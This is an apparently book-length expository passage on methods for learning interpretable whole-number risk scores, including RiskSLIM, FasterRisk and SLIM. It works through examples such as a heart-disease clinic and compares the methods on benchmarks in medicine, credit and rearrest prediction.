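Most methods for learning risk scores turn a total s into a probability with the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The total includes a constant, which replaces the threshold. A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by e, about 2.7.

The logistic loss for a person with score s is ln(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), where y is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what happened, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large loss. If everyone in a group gets the same predicted risk, the average loss is lowest when that risk equals the share of the group who had the outcome. For the ten patients, that share is 30%, and the average loss is 0.61 at a predicted risk of 30%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.76 at 10% and 1.39 at 1%.

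A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Ustun and Rudin measure calibration error by taking the difference between predicted and observed risk at each total and averaging it over everyone. In their experiments, scores with lower logistic loss usually had lower calibration error.

The heart-check clinic could give 3 points for being 60 or over, 3 for smoking and 4 for high blood pressure, with a constant of −5. For its 100 past patients this gives:

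| Conditions | Total | Predicted risk | Developed heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0.7% | 0 of 30 |
| 60 or over only, or smoker only | −2 | 11.9% | 3 of 22 |
| High blood pressure only | −1 | 26.9% | 3 of 14 |
| 60 or over, smoker | 1 | 73.1% | 3 of 4 |
| High blood pressure and one other | 2 | 88.1% | 19 of 22 |
| All three | 5 | 99.3% | 8 of 8 |

The average loss is 0.275 and the calibration error is 1.9 percentage points. A printed version would leave out the constant and list the risks beside totals of 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10.

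Predicting yes whenever the risk is above 50% gives the 2-of-3 rule again, with its ten mistakes. Multiplying the points and the constant by ten would not change any of these predictions, but it would push every predicted risk to almost 0% or 100% and raise the average loss to 1.60.

### What rounding does to a regression

The traditional way to make a risk score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give an example of a regression whose largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding deletes the last three. A common remedy is to rescale the weights first so that the largest becomes 5, which here means multiplying by 3.45:

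| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weight | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| Rounded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rescaled, then rounded | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| The same, divided by 3.45 | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 4.35 |

For a person with only the last three features, the regression multiplies the odds by 2.3. The rounded score omits those features. The rescaled score keeps them in roughly the right proportions, but its total is too large for the logistic curve and multiplies the odds by 55. Dividing the total by 3.45 before applying the curve reduces that factor to 3.2.

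Ustun and Rudin tested rescaled rounding without that division on six public datasets, with at most five features per score. It ranked people better than plain rounding on all six. On data about rearrest after prison, for example, the area under the ROC curve was 0.692, compared with 0.555 for plain rounding. But its calibration error on held-out data ranged from 8.0% to 29.5%, compared with 2.6% to 22.1% for plain rounding. Refitting the curve afterwards spreads the probabilities out again, but it cannot restore a deleted feature or correct the order of the totals.

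A low calibration error can also be misleading, because a score can have one without separating likely cases from unlikely ones. On a telemarketing dataset, plain rounding deleted every feature and gave each customer the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Since 11.3% of customers opened one, the calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, the lowest of any method.

Rounding works much better when it takes the loss into account. Ustun and Rudin's sequential rounding rounds one weight at a time, choosing the weight and direction that give the lowest loss. A polishing step then changes one weight at a time as long as the loss keeps falling.

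### RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin's main method, RiskSLIM, skips the regression and searches over whole-number points directly. It minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × model size,

with each point value limited to a range such as −5 to 5. C₀ and any added constraints work as they do in SLIM.

This is harder to solve than SLIM's problem because the loss is a curve, and a standard integer program needs straight lines. RiskSLIM replaces the curve with tangents. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a tangent never rises above it, and the highest of several tangents is an underestimate of the loss made of straight pieces. The basic method, called a cutting-plane algorithm, repeats three steps:

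1. An integer-programming solver finds the score that minimises the underestimate. No score can do better than this minimum, so it is a lower bound.
2. The program computes the true loss of that score. The lowest true loss so far is an upper bound.
3. The program adds a new tangent at that score, which makes the underestimate more accurate there.

It stops when the bounds meet. For example, suppose the clinic's score has no features and only a whole-number constant from −5 to 5. Of the 100 patients, 36 developed heart disease. Starting with a tangent at 0, where the loss is 0.693, the search takes three rounds:

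| Tangents at | Lowest point of the underestimate | Lower bound | True loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −0.007 | 1.807 |
| 0, −5 | −1 | 0.553 | 0.673 |
| 0, −5, −1 | −1 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The best constant is −1, and the program proves this without computing the loss for most other values. It reads the patient records only when it adds a tangent, so for a given set of features, computing time grows in proportion to the number of patients.

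#### Why the basic method stalls

In each round, the solver must prove that its answer is optimal. If it stops early, the lower bound could be too high and the search could end at the wrong score. With real-valued weights and no limit on the number of features, each round is a linear program that solves quickly, but whole-number points make it an integer program that gets harder with every added tangent. On an artificial dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases, the basic method got stuck in round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours.

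Ustun and Rudin's lattice cutting-plane algorithm keeps one search going instead of starting a new one each round. It divides the possible scores into regions and solves a linear program for each, which is easy because points can be fractions. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points for smoking, the algorithm splits the region into one with at most 2 points and one with at least 3. If the solution has only whole numbers, it computes the true loss and adds a tangent there, which improves the underestimate of the loss in every region. It discards regions whose lower bound is worse than the best score found so far. The smallest lower bound among the remaining regions is always valid for the whole problem, so the algorithm doesn't have to finish a hard integer program to get one.

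On the same artificial dataset, this algorithm came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached the optimum in 234 minutes, after adding 11,665 tangents. The final version also rounds and polishes candidates during the search. It calculates the loss faster with a lookup table, which works because whole-number points allow only a limited number of totals.

#### Gaps and run times

Ustun and Rudin gave RiskSLIM 20 minutes per problem on one processor. The table shows the loss of scores with at most five features. The third column of losses comes from fitting 1,100 regressions with different penalties, then rounding and polishing each one.

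| Dataset | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | 1,100 regressions, polished | RiskSLIM | RiskSLIM's optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.465 | 0.777 | 0.383 | 0.385 | 9.7% |
| Mammograms | 0.526 | 0.745 | 0.480 | 0.469 | 0.0% |
| Mushrooms | 0.543 | 0.293 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.0% |
| Rearrest | 0.643 | 1.437 | 0.618 | 0.609 | 3.9% |
| Spam | 0.666 | 1.090 | 0.381 | 0.349 | 27.8% |
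| Telemarketing | 0.352 | 11.923 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 3.5% |

Giving everyone a risk of 50% results in a loss of 0.693, and rescaled rounding had a higher loss than that on five of the six datasets. On the telemarketing data, its loss was the same as if it had given each outcome that occurred a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

RiskSLIM proved its score optimal on two datasets. On the income data it left a gap of 9.7%, and its score was not optimal, because rounding and polishing found one with a slightly lower loss. Ustun and Rudin say the search takes longer when features are strongly correlated, when inputs are measured quantities and when the outcome is hard to predict. Extra constraints need not slow it down much. The seizure score had about twenty, and RiskSLIM proved it optimal within 20 minutes.

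### FasterRisk

In RiskSLIM, each point always multiplies the odds by 2.7. A feature that really multiplies them by 1.35 must therefore get either no points or one point, which makes its effect much too strong. Liu and colleagues add a multiplier m and compute the risk as 1/(1 + e^(−total/m)). Rescaled rounding leaves out this division by m. The user still adds whole numbers from −5 to 5, and only the risk table changes.

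RiskSLIM and FasterRisk each produced a five-feature score for whether a breast lesion is malignant. In RiskSLIM's score, an irregular shape is worth 1 point and a circumscribed (clearly bounded) margin is worth −2. In FasterRisk's score, they are worth 4 and −5, and m is about 3.3. Dividing by m converts these to 1.2 and −1.5 on RiskSLIM's scale, where points must be whole numbers.

FasterRisk works in three steps:

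1. **Beam search.** The program starts with a constant and tries adding each feature in turn. It keeps the ten best one-feature formulas, extends each by another feature, keeps the ten best of those, and so on up to the size limit. The weights are real numbers between −5 and 5.
2. **A pool of alternatives.** It removes one feature at a time from the best formula, tries up to 50 replacements for it, and refits the weights. It keeps every formula whose loss is at most 30% higher than the best one's.
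3. **Multipliers.** For each formula it tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that turns the largest weight into 5. It scales the weights, rounds them one at a time and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The beam search assumes that one of the best formulas with k features contains one of the best with k − 1. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since two features can be useful only together. The pool gives users a choice of formulas. For example, two of the mammogram scores differ in one feature (an oval shape in one, age 45 or over in the other) and reached areas under the ROC curve of 0.853 and 0.859 on held-out patients. However, a tolerance of 30% also lets in formulas clearly worse than the best one.

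Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that rounding adds. Let u be the fractional part of a weight. Rounding up with probability u, and down otherwise, would leave the weight unchanged on average, with a variance of u(1 − u). At least one of the two choices must give a loss no higher than the average under this random rounding, and the program picks the better one. For yes-or-no features, this limits the rise in average loss to at most the square root of the sum of u(1 − u) over all the weights, including the constant. With five features this can be as high as 1.22, which is too large to be useful when a typical loss is 0.4. A multiplier of m divides this worst case by m, so at m = 5 it is 0.24.

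#### Speed and loss against RiskSLIM

FasterRisk took less than five minutes on each of nine datasets. With a limit of 15 minutes, RiskSLIM finished every size on the small mammogram dataset but ran out of time on larger problems:

| Dataset | Yes-or-no features | Largest score RiskSLIM finished |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 113 | 7 features |
| Income | 36 | 4 features |
| Telemarketing | 55 | 3 features |
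| Rearrest (a different dataset, COMPAS) | 134 | 2 features |
| Loan default | 1,917 | 1 feature |

Given an hour per problem, RiskSLIM still produced scores with a higher loss than FasterRisk's in almost all cases. Liu and colleagues then ran RiskSLIM for four days on one training split, with ten features. FasterRisk's loss was still lower except on the mushroom and spam data, where the two were close.

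RiskSLIM and FasterRisk differ in both the search and the multiplier. Even the best score that RiskSLIM's own problem allows could do worse than FasterRisk's, because FasterRisk chooses from a much larger set of scores. When Liu and colleagues switched off parts of FasterRisk, they found that the multiplier mattered particularly on seven of the nine datasets, so RiskSLIM would probably still have done worse with more computing time. However, RiskSLIM provides an optimality gap and accepts constraints that link features or limit false positives. FasterRisk can limit the range of each feature's points, but it provides no proof of optimality.

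#### Proofs for real-valued weights

Later work has made progress towards that proof, although *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes exact methods for sparse logistic regression as less mature than those for least-squares regression. The method in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (2025), which covers a family of models that includes logistic regression, proved a formula optimal within 2 minutes on three of four large datasets and within 10 minutes on the fourth. Two commercial solvers took far longer or exceeded a 30-minute limit. A version for graphics processors, in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026), often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same two solvers.

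These methods find real-valued weights, not whole-number points, but their proofs would still be useful for scores, because a whole-number score divided by its multiplier is a formula with real-valued weights. The lowest loss of any real-valued formula with five features is therefore a lower bound on the loss of every five-feature score, and a FasterRisk score with a loss close to that bound would need no further search. But both methods add a penalty on the squared weights, so the bound applies to the loss plus that penalty.

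### Other objectives

The logistic loss covers the whole range of probabilities, but a clinic may only care about a few. Suppose it would invite anyone with a risk of at least 20%. It is then willing to accept four needless invitations to find one case, so a needless invitation costs a quarter as much as a case found is worth. Decision researchers use this to define the net benefit at a risk threshold p:

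share of people correctly given a yes − share wrongly given a yes × p/(1 − p)

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) trains scores to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at several thresholds, minus a penalty for each feature used. The score has one set of whole-number points and a separate cut-off for each threshold. A total between the cut-offs for 10% and 20% means a risk in that range, so the probability rises in steps, not along a logistic curve. With a single threshold of 50%, the weight on false positives, p/(1 − p), is 1, so maximising net benefit is the same as minimising mistakes, which is SLIM's objective.

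Chi and Birbil prove that adjusting the probabilities after training can make them match the observed frequencies on the training data without lowering the area under the net benefit curve at the chosen thresholds. For large datasets, they replace the exact integer program with simulated annealing, a random search that gradually accepts fewer changes for the worse. They tested the method on eight public datasets and a large credit-risk dataset, and report that it did as well as or better than SLIM, RiskSLIM, logistic regression, the lasso and decision trees. Developers must choose the thresholds before training, which is a drawback of the method.

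*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) maximizes an approximation of the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It limits the number of questions a user must answer rather than the number of features, which makes sense when several yes-or-no features come from one question, such as a person's age. AUC depends only on the order of the totals, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities assigned to them are accurate. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes scores that refine the probability as a person goes down the list.

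#### Predicting a quantity

Some yes-or-no diagnoses are cut-offs on a measurement. For example, doctors diagnose pulmonary hypertension when the average pressure in the lung artery is above 20 mmHg. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns a score that predicts the pressure itself. It minimises the squared error with a limit on the number of features, using either FasterRisk's beam search or an exact search. The points are decimals, so the score is hard to add up in your head.

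The data were 2,051 pressure measurements from 1,918 patients, with values above 25 mmHg counted as positive. With five features, RegScore's predictions were off by about 8.5 mmHg on average, which is large compared with the 25 mmHg cut-off. It classified 86.6% of held-out cases correctly, compared with 85.4% for FasterRisk and 85.2% for RiskSLIM. About 82% of the measurements were positive, so always predicting positive would be nearly as accurate. RegScore's small advantage could come from its use of decimals as much as from predicting the pressure itself. With 50 features, the average error fell to 7.7 mmHg and accuracy rose to 88%, but adding up 50 decimals by hand is impractical.

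#### More than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, each feature can have separate points for each outcome, so a person has one total per outcome. The probability of an outcome is e to the power of its total, divided by the sum of these powers over all outcomes. Totals of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%. The model predicts the outcome with the highest total. Subtracting one outcome's points from another's gives an ordinary thresholded score that compares the two, and the model predicts an outcome when it passes such a score against every other outcome. The prediction is therefore an AND of thresholded scores, which is generally harder to state as a short rule than a single thresholded score.

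Grzeszczyk and colleagues describe one such method, Multiclass Interpretable Scoring Systems (MISS), which builds on RiskSLIM. They tested it only on the two-outcome version of their pressure data, where it classified 84.5% of cases correctly.

### What a single cut-off discards

The clinic's risk score gives a different rule at each risk threshold. The last column shows the net benefit if the clinic uses the 2-of-3 rule regardless:

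| Invite at a risk of | Equivalent rule | Cases found | Needless invitations | Net benefit | Net benefit of 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | any of the three conditions | 36 | 34 | 0.322 | 0.296 |
| 20% | high blood pressure, or both of the others | 33 | 15 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| 50% | any two of the three | 30 | 4 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

For a clinic that would invite people with a risk of 10% or more, using the 2-of-3 rule is as bad as missing 2.7 more cases per 100 patients. With a 20% threshold, the loss is negligible.

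The rule also predicts less well than the full score, even if each of its two groups gets its own probability. Of the 34 people it invites, 30 developed heart disease (88%), and of the other 66, six did (9%). Predicting these percentages gives an average loss of 0.324, against 0.275 for the full score. Most of the difference comes from the people not invited, because the rule gives the same probability to the 30 patients with no conditions, none of whom became ill, and the 14 with high blood pressure, three of whom did.

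Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues defend the cutoff because they regard a clinical score as a tool for making a decision, not an approximation to a continuous prediction. They also argue that the extra arithmetic makes the score harder to use at the bedside. Their position is reasonable when everyone who uses the score would act at the same level of risk.

A cut can also hide differences between scores that hardly matter. RiskSLIM's mammogram score gives 1 point for an irregular shape, 1 for age 60 or over, −1 for an oval shape, −1 for an obscured margin and −2 for a circumscribed one. The FasterRisk score gives 4 for an irregular shape, 3 for age 60 or over, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin, −2 for an oval shape and −5 for a circumscribed margin. Their risks reach 50% at totals of 0 and 2. A lesion has only one shape and one type of margin, and with that restriction both scores reduce to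 short rules at 50%:

- If the shape is irregular, the answer is yes unless the margin is circumscribed and the patient is under 60.
- If the shape is not irregular, the answer is yes when the margin is not circumscribed and at least two of three conditions hold. Two of these are the same for both scores: the patient is 60 or over, and the shape is not oval. The third is "the margin is not obscured" for RiskSLIM and "the margin is spiculated" for FasterRisk.

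With RiskSLIM's score, patients who get a yes from this rule have predicted risks from 50% to 88%, and those who get a no have predicted risks from 5% to 27%. Few doctors would leave a lesion alone at a 27% risk of cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the same score gives a much shorter rule, with a yes for everyone except patients under 60 whose lesion is oval and circumscribed.

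## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy and size

On tabular data about people, such as medical or criminal records, a score with about five features is usually within a few percentage points of the accuracy of models that use all the features. The tests behind this finding vary in quality, and some compare the small score with weak or poorly tuned alternatives. On certain kinds of data, larger models are clearly more accurate.

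### The sleep apnea comparison

Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM with eight other methods on the 1,922 sleep apnea patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, seven of the nine methods did as follows:

| Method | Size | Apnea cases found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 features | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 features | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 features | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 features | 66.0% | 20.6% |
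| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 31 features | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 33 features | 64.3% | 20.8% |
| CART decision tree | 8 leaves | 93.0% | 70.4% |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but removes no feature. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. The decision tree detected nearly all the apnea cases but also flagged 70% of the people without apnea, and none of the 39 settings that Ustun and Rudin tried brought that rate below 20%.

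The lasso found 29.3% of cases and SLIM found 61.4%, but this gap overstates SLIM's advantage because the lasso also had far fewer false positives. To compare them at the same false-positive rate, suppose a clinic used the lasso score and also sent for testing a random 13.5% of the people the score rejects. Its false-positive rate would rise to 20.9% and its share of cases found to 38.8%, so SLIM would be about 23 points ahead instead of 32. Ustun and Rudin compared SLIM, the lasso and the elastic net more fully, at false-positive rates from 5% to 95% and with at most five features. SLIM found more cases across the whole range.

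The lasso was also at a disadvantage because its penalty shrinks the weights it keeps. People often correct this by using the lasso only to choose the features, then refitting the weights without the penalty. Ustun and Rudin's 39,000 lasso settings did not include this second step, and refitting might have reduced the difference. However, they chose the best setting for each competing method by its test results, which favours those methods.

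The advantage over larger models disappears without a limit on size. Rudin and Ustun's later paper, *Optimized Scoring Systems*, reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.770 for SLIM and 0.759 for a support vector machine with a curved boundary, both using only medical records. The SLIM figure belongs to a family of scores, one for each balance between missed cases and false positives, so no single score achieves it. Rudin and Ustun say that most methods perform alike without practical limits, and that differences appear when doctors ask for few features or few false positives.

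### Eight public datasets

Ustun and Rudin also ran the nine methods on eight public datasets. Four of them show the range of results:

| Dataset | Cases | SLIM | Lasso | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0.0% error, 7 features | 0.0%, 21 features | 0.0%, tree with 9 leaves |
| Breast biopsies | 683 | 3.4%, 2 features | 3.4%, 9 features | 3.1%, straight support vector machine with 9 features |
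| Bankruptcy | 250 | 0.8%, 3 features | 0.0%, 3 features | 0.4%, ridge regression with 6 features |
| Spam | 4,601 | 6.3%, 34 features | 10.0%, 28 features | 11.1%, tree with 7 leaves |

The most striking result is on the mushroom data, where SLIM uses 7 features and the lasso uses 21, but most of that difference comes from counting lasso features with small weights. Nine of the 21 lasso weights exceed 2 in absolute value. The other twelve are all below 0.9, and three of them round to 0.00. The nine features with large weights are the seven in SLIM's score, with narrow gills in place of broad ones, plus a foul smell and a scaly stalk below the ring. SLIM's score makes no errors with its seven features, so a regression refitted on the nine without a penalty could also have made none. A fairer comparison is therefore 7 features against at most 9.

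For the breast biopsies, SLIM's two features are grades from 1 to 10 rather than yes-or-no conditions, so a person has to multiply each grade by its points before adding. The 5-of-8 rule from the same paper needs only counting. Its error was 4.8%, or about 33 mistakes on 683 patients, compared with 23 for SLIM's two-feature score and 21 for the support vector machine. The standard deviation of the error across the ten test groups was 2.0 points for SLIM and 2.5 for the 5-of-8 rule, so the results are too variable to rank these methods reliably. The bankruptcy dataset is smaller still, and SLIM's 0.8% error there amounts to two firms.

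SLIM beat the lasso by the widest margin on the spam dataset, but it needed 34 features to do so, too many for a person to add up. On the heart disease and mammogram data, the lasso did better than SLIM at larger model sizes. Ustun and Rudin attribute this to SLIM's whole-number points, which restrict it more as the number of features grows.

Ustun and Rudin tuned the nonlinear methods less than the linear ones. They tried 1,000 penalties for the lasso and 19,000 settings for the elastic net, but left the decision trees on their default settings. The curved support vector machine had an error of 1.3% on the spam training data and 13.7% on the test data, which suggests that its settings let it memorise the training emails. They did not include random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The comparison is a reasonable test of SLIM against other linear methods, but it provides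 little evidence about the strongest large models.

### Equal weights

The finding that crude scores do well is much older than SLIM. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression with two ways of setting weights that do not fit them to the outcome. One gives every predictor the same weight, and the other draws the weights at random. In both, a person decides beforehand whether each predictor should count for or against, and puts all the predictors on the same scale. The figures are correlations between the prediction and the outcome:

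| Prediction | People | Predictors | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university teachers | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, the largest dataset, where it had 78 people per predictor. It had nine per predictor for the grades and about 18 for the teachers' ratings, where Dawes fitted the weights on half of the students. According to Dawes, a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new cases, because weights fitted to few cases pick up chance patterns. When data are plentiful, equal weights can be considerably less accurate. For the psychiatric patients, the correlation of 0.34 with equal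 weights corresponds to 12% of the variation in the diagnosis, and the 0.46 with regression to 21%.

Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the order in which a score ranks people. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different predictor. More generally, for n uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, a score with positive weights w₁ to wₙ has this correlation with the equal-weight score:

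(w₁ + … + wₙ) / (√n · ‖w‖)

If the five conditions are independent and equally common, the CHADS₂ score, with points of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, has a correlation of 0.95 with a score that weights them equally. For the ten-line decision list whose smallest possible points run from 55 down to 1, the correlation is only 0.65. Equal weights are therefore a good substitute for most medical scores but a poor one for a rule in which one feature overrides the rest. Dawes also warns that the flat maximum may fail when the predictors are negatively correlated.

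Sometimes a single predictor does as well as a linear model. Dawes describes a study in which bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years and were right 74% of the time on average. Linear models in other studies of the same task reached about 78%. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms (80%) correctly, a lead over the linear models of only about one firm in 60.

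### Simple rules in 22 domains

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested a method that practitioners can carry out with ordinary software. It repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit until it reaches the chosen number of features. It then fits a lasso regression on only those features, rescales the weights so that the largest becomes 3, and rounds them to whole numbers.

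On 21 public datasets with an average of 20 features, rules with at most five features and points from −3 to 3 had an average area under the ROC curve of 87%. Logistic regression on all the features did about as well, and random forests reached 92%. For rules with one to ten features, rounding the weights to this range lowered the area under the curve by less than one percentage point.

Jung and colleagues counted features before turning them into yes-or-no conditions. Their five-feature rule for predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date uses age, earlier missed dates, type of charge, housing and type of defence lawyer. But it has 14 lines with points, so its model size is 14 in the sense used for SLIM.

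Jung and colleagues measured size in yes-or-no conditions when they compared the recipe with SLIM. Each method could use at most five conditions and points from −3 to 3, and SLIM had up to six hours per model. Both had an average accuracy of 86%. SLIM proved its score optimal on seven datasets, and the recipe was almost exactly as accurate on those. So exact search adds little accuracy at this size. Its benefits are the proof of optimality and the ability to meet requirements such as a limit on false positives, which the recipe cannot guarantee. The comparison covered only verdicts, and the tests of RiskSLIM found that rounding does more damage to probabilities. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate the probability for each total from the frequency of the outcome among past cases with that total.

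The 22nd domain was the decision to release a defendant before trial or set bail. The researchers noted that people could challenge some features of the five-feature rule, such as unstable housing. After talking with experts in the prosecutor's office that supplied the data, they kept only age and the number of earlier missed court dates. The two-feature score performed almost identically to a random forest with 64 features. At one cut-off, the rule is to set bail for people under 31 who have missed a court date and people under 51 who have missed at least two.

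The researchers estimated that this rule would release 79% of defendants, with 13.0% failing to appear. The judges released 69%, and 13.3% failed to appear. The estimates rely partly on a statistical model because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. A hidden factor that doubled a defendant's odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, would typically change the estimated failure-to-appear rate by about half a percentage point.

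### Predicting rearrest

Predicting rearrest is a contested use of large models, and small scores closely match their accuracy. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with 137 inputs that is used in American courts, with a linear formula that used only age and the number of past convictions. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on defendants from Broward County, Florida, and the formula did slightly better.

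In the same study, people without criminal-justice expertise reached 62% accuracy. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with nearly identical results, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The finding that people match algorithms therefore depends on the dataset, and it is not evidence about whether a small formula can match a large one.

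A larger comparison used records of 33,796 people released from American prisons in 1994. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes 48 yes-or-no features, such as "at least five prior arrests", and six outcomes over the next three years, ranging from any arrest (59% of the prisoners) to an arrest for murder or manslaughter (0.7%). Rudin and Ustun report that most methods, including SLIM, random forests and boosting, performed almost identically on all six outcomes, but three methods that produce decision trees or rules sometimes did badly. Boosting builds a large model from many small ones, each correcting the errors of those before it.

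The yes-or-no features could have held back methods that make good use of numbers. When the researchers put the original numbers back, two kinds of decision tree improved by 4.6% on drug arrests, and the curved support vector machine improved by 7.7% on fatal violence. Most methods hardly changed. The improvement on fatal violence also rests on only about 240 prisoners who had that outcome.

#### Accuracy against size

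The published figures for "any arrest" allow a rough curve of accuracy against the number of features:

| Features | Rule | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | predict arrest for everyone | 59% |
| 1 | predict arrest after at least two prior arrests | about 66% |
| 5 | SLIM's score | about 68% |

The middle figure follows from two numbers in the 2015 paper. There, 78% of prisoners had at least two prior arrests, and 66% of those were arrested again. Since 59% of all prisoners were arrested again, about 34% of the others must have been, so the one-feature rule is right for about 66% of each group. SLIM's score adds 2 points for release at age 18 to 24, 2 for at least five prior arrests and 1 for a prior misdemeanour arrest, and subtracts 1 for no prior arrests and 1 for release at 40 or over. It predicts an arrest when the total is above 1. On test data, it correctly flagged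 76.6% of the people who were later arrested and wrongly flagged 44.5% of the others, so it was right for about 68% of people overall.

Accuracy rises by seven percentage points with the first feature and by about two more with the next four together. After that it is nearly flat, since methods with all 48 features performed about the same as SLIM. With a penalty of one percentage point per feature (C₀ = 0.01 in SLIM), the one-feature rule is the better choice, because its errors and penalty add up to 35 points, against 37 for the five-feature score. The five-feature score becomes worthwhile only when the penalty drops to about half a point per feature.

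The curve may flatten partly because the records leave out information that a larger model could use. They contain almost nothing about education and nothing about family, employment or re-entry programmes, and fewer than 14% of the prisoners had a valid entry for drug treatment. With richer records, the curve might keep rising for longer.

### Why so many models tie

Dawes's explanation, a lack of data, does not fit the prison records, which have about 700 people for each feature. A better explanation is that the outcome is hard to predict, so giving a whole group of people the worse verdict lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population and its members have the outcome with probability p. Changing the verdict for the whole group from the better one to the worse one lowers accuracy by s × |2p − 1|. If the group is 10% of the population, accuracy falls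 by one percentage point when p is 55% and by ten when p is 100%.

This helps a smaller model on the clinic's 100 past patients. The two-feature rule "60 or over and high blood pressure" makes only three more mistakes than the 2-of-3 rule, because the two rules differ on seven patients. The 2-of-3 rule predicts illness for all seven, and the two-feature rule predicts it for none of them. Four were smokers of 60 or over with normal blood pressure, and three of them became ill, so the two-feature rule makes two more mistakes on this group. The other three were younger smokers with high blood pressure, and two of them became ill, so it makes one more mistake on them.

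If everyone in each group had their group's majority outcome, the 2-of-3 rule would make no mistakes and the two-feature rule would make seven. Because the real outcomes are noisy, dropping a feature adds fewer than half as many mistakes.

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that predict almost equally well. Rudin and Ustun argue that such a collection could include simple models. This is a reason to search for a simple one, but it does not prove that one always exists. An exact search can settle the question for a given dataset and size, because its lower bound shows how accurate any score of that size could be on the training data.

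Jung and colleagues offer a different calculation for scores that rank people. They treat the total from a full regression as the true score and assume that simplifying it adds random noise. If the true scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among people with and without the outcome, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full regression) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and γ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the true scores within each group. Across the 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22 for rules with five features. Noise at that level lowers a full regression's area from 90% to about 88%, and even γ = 0.5 lowers it only to 85%.

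This explains why simple rules tie with regressions on all the features. It cannot explain why they tie with random forests, because the calculation assumes that the full regression is correct. If the real pattern is not a sum of separate effects, the full regression also fails to capture it.

### Where larger models win

Random forests' five-point lead in the 21 datasets amounts to more than a third fewer ordering errors. An area under the ROC curve of 87% means that the simple rule misorders about 13 in 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case, while the random forest misorders about 8. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since logistic regression on all the features, including the original numbers, did no better than the five-feature rules. The random forests probably gained from interactions between features, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

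A chess dataset is the clearest example. Each case gives the positions of a white king, a white rook and a black king, and the task is to predict whether White can win. Jung and colleagues report that every linear model did badly on it. The outcome depends heavily on where the pieces stand relative to each other. For example, a black king can save the game by capturing the rook, but only from a neighbouring square, and no single position of either piece makes this more likely in general. XOR poses the same difficulty and cannot be represented by a thresholded linear score. The outcome also contains no noise, so when a model gets a group of positions wrong, every case in that group counts as an error.

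The mushroom data are just as free of noise, since the descriptions come from a field guide, yet a score with seven features makes no errors on them. A small model can therefore succeed on data with little noise, but only if the real pattern is itself simple, because an approximate model makes errors that a more exact one would avoid.

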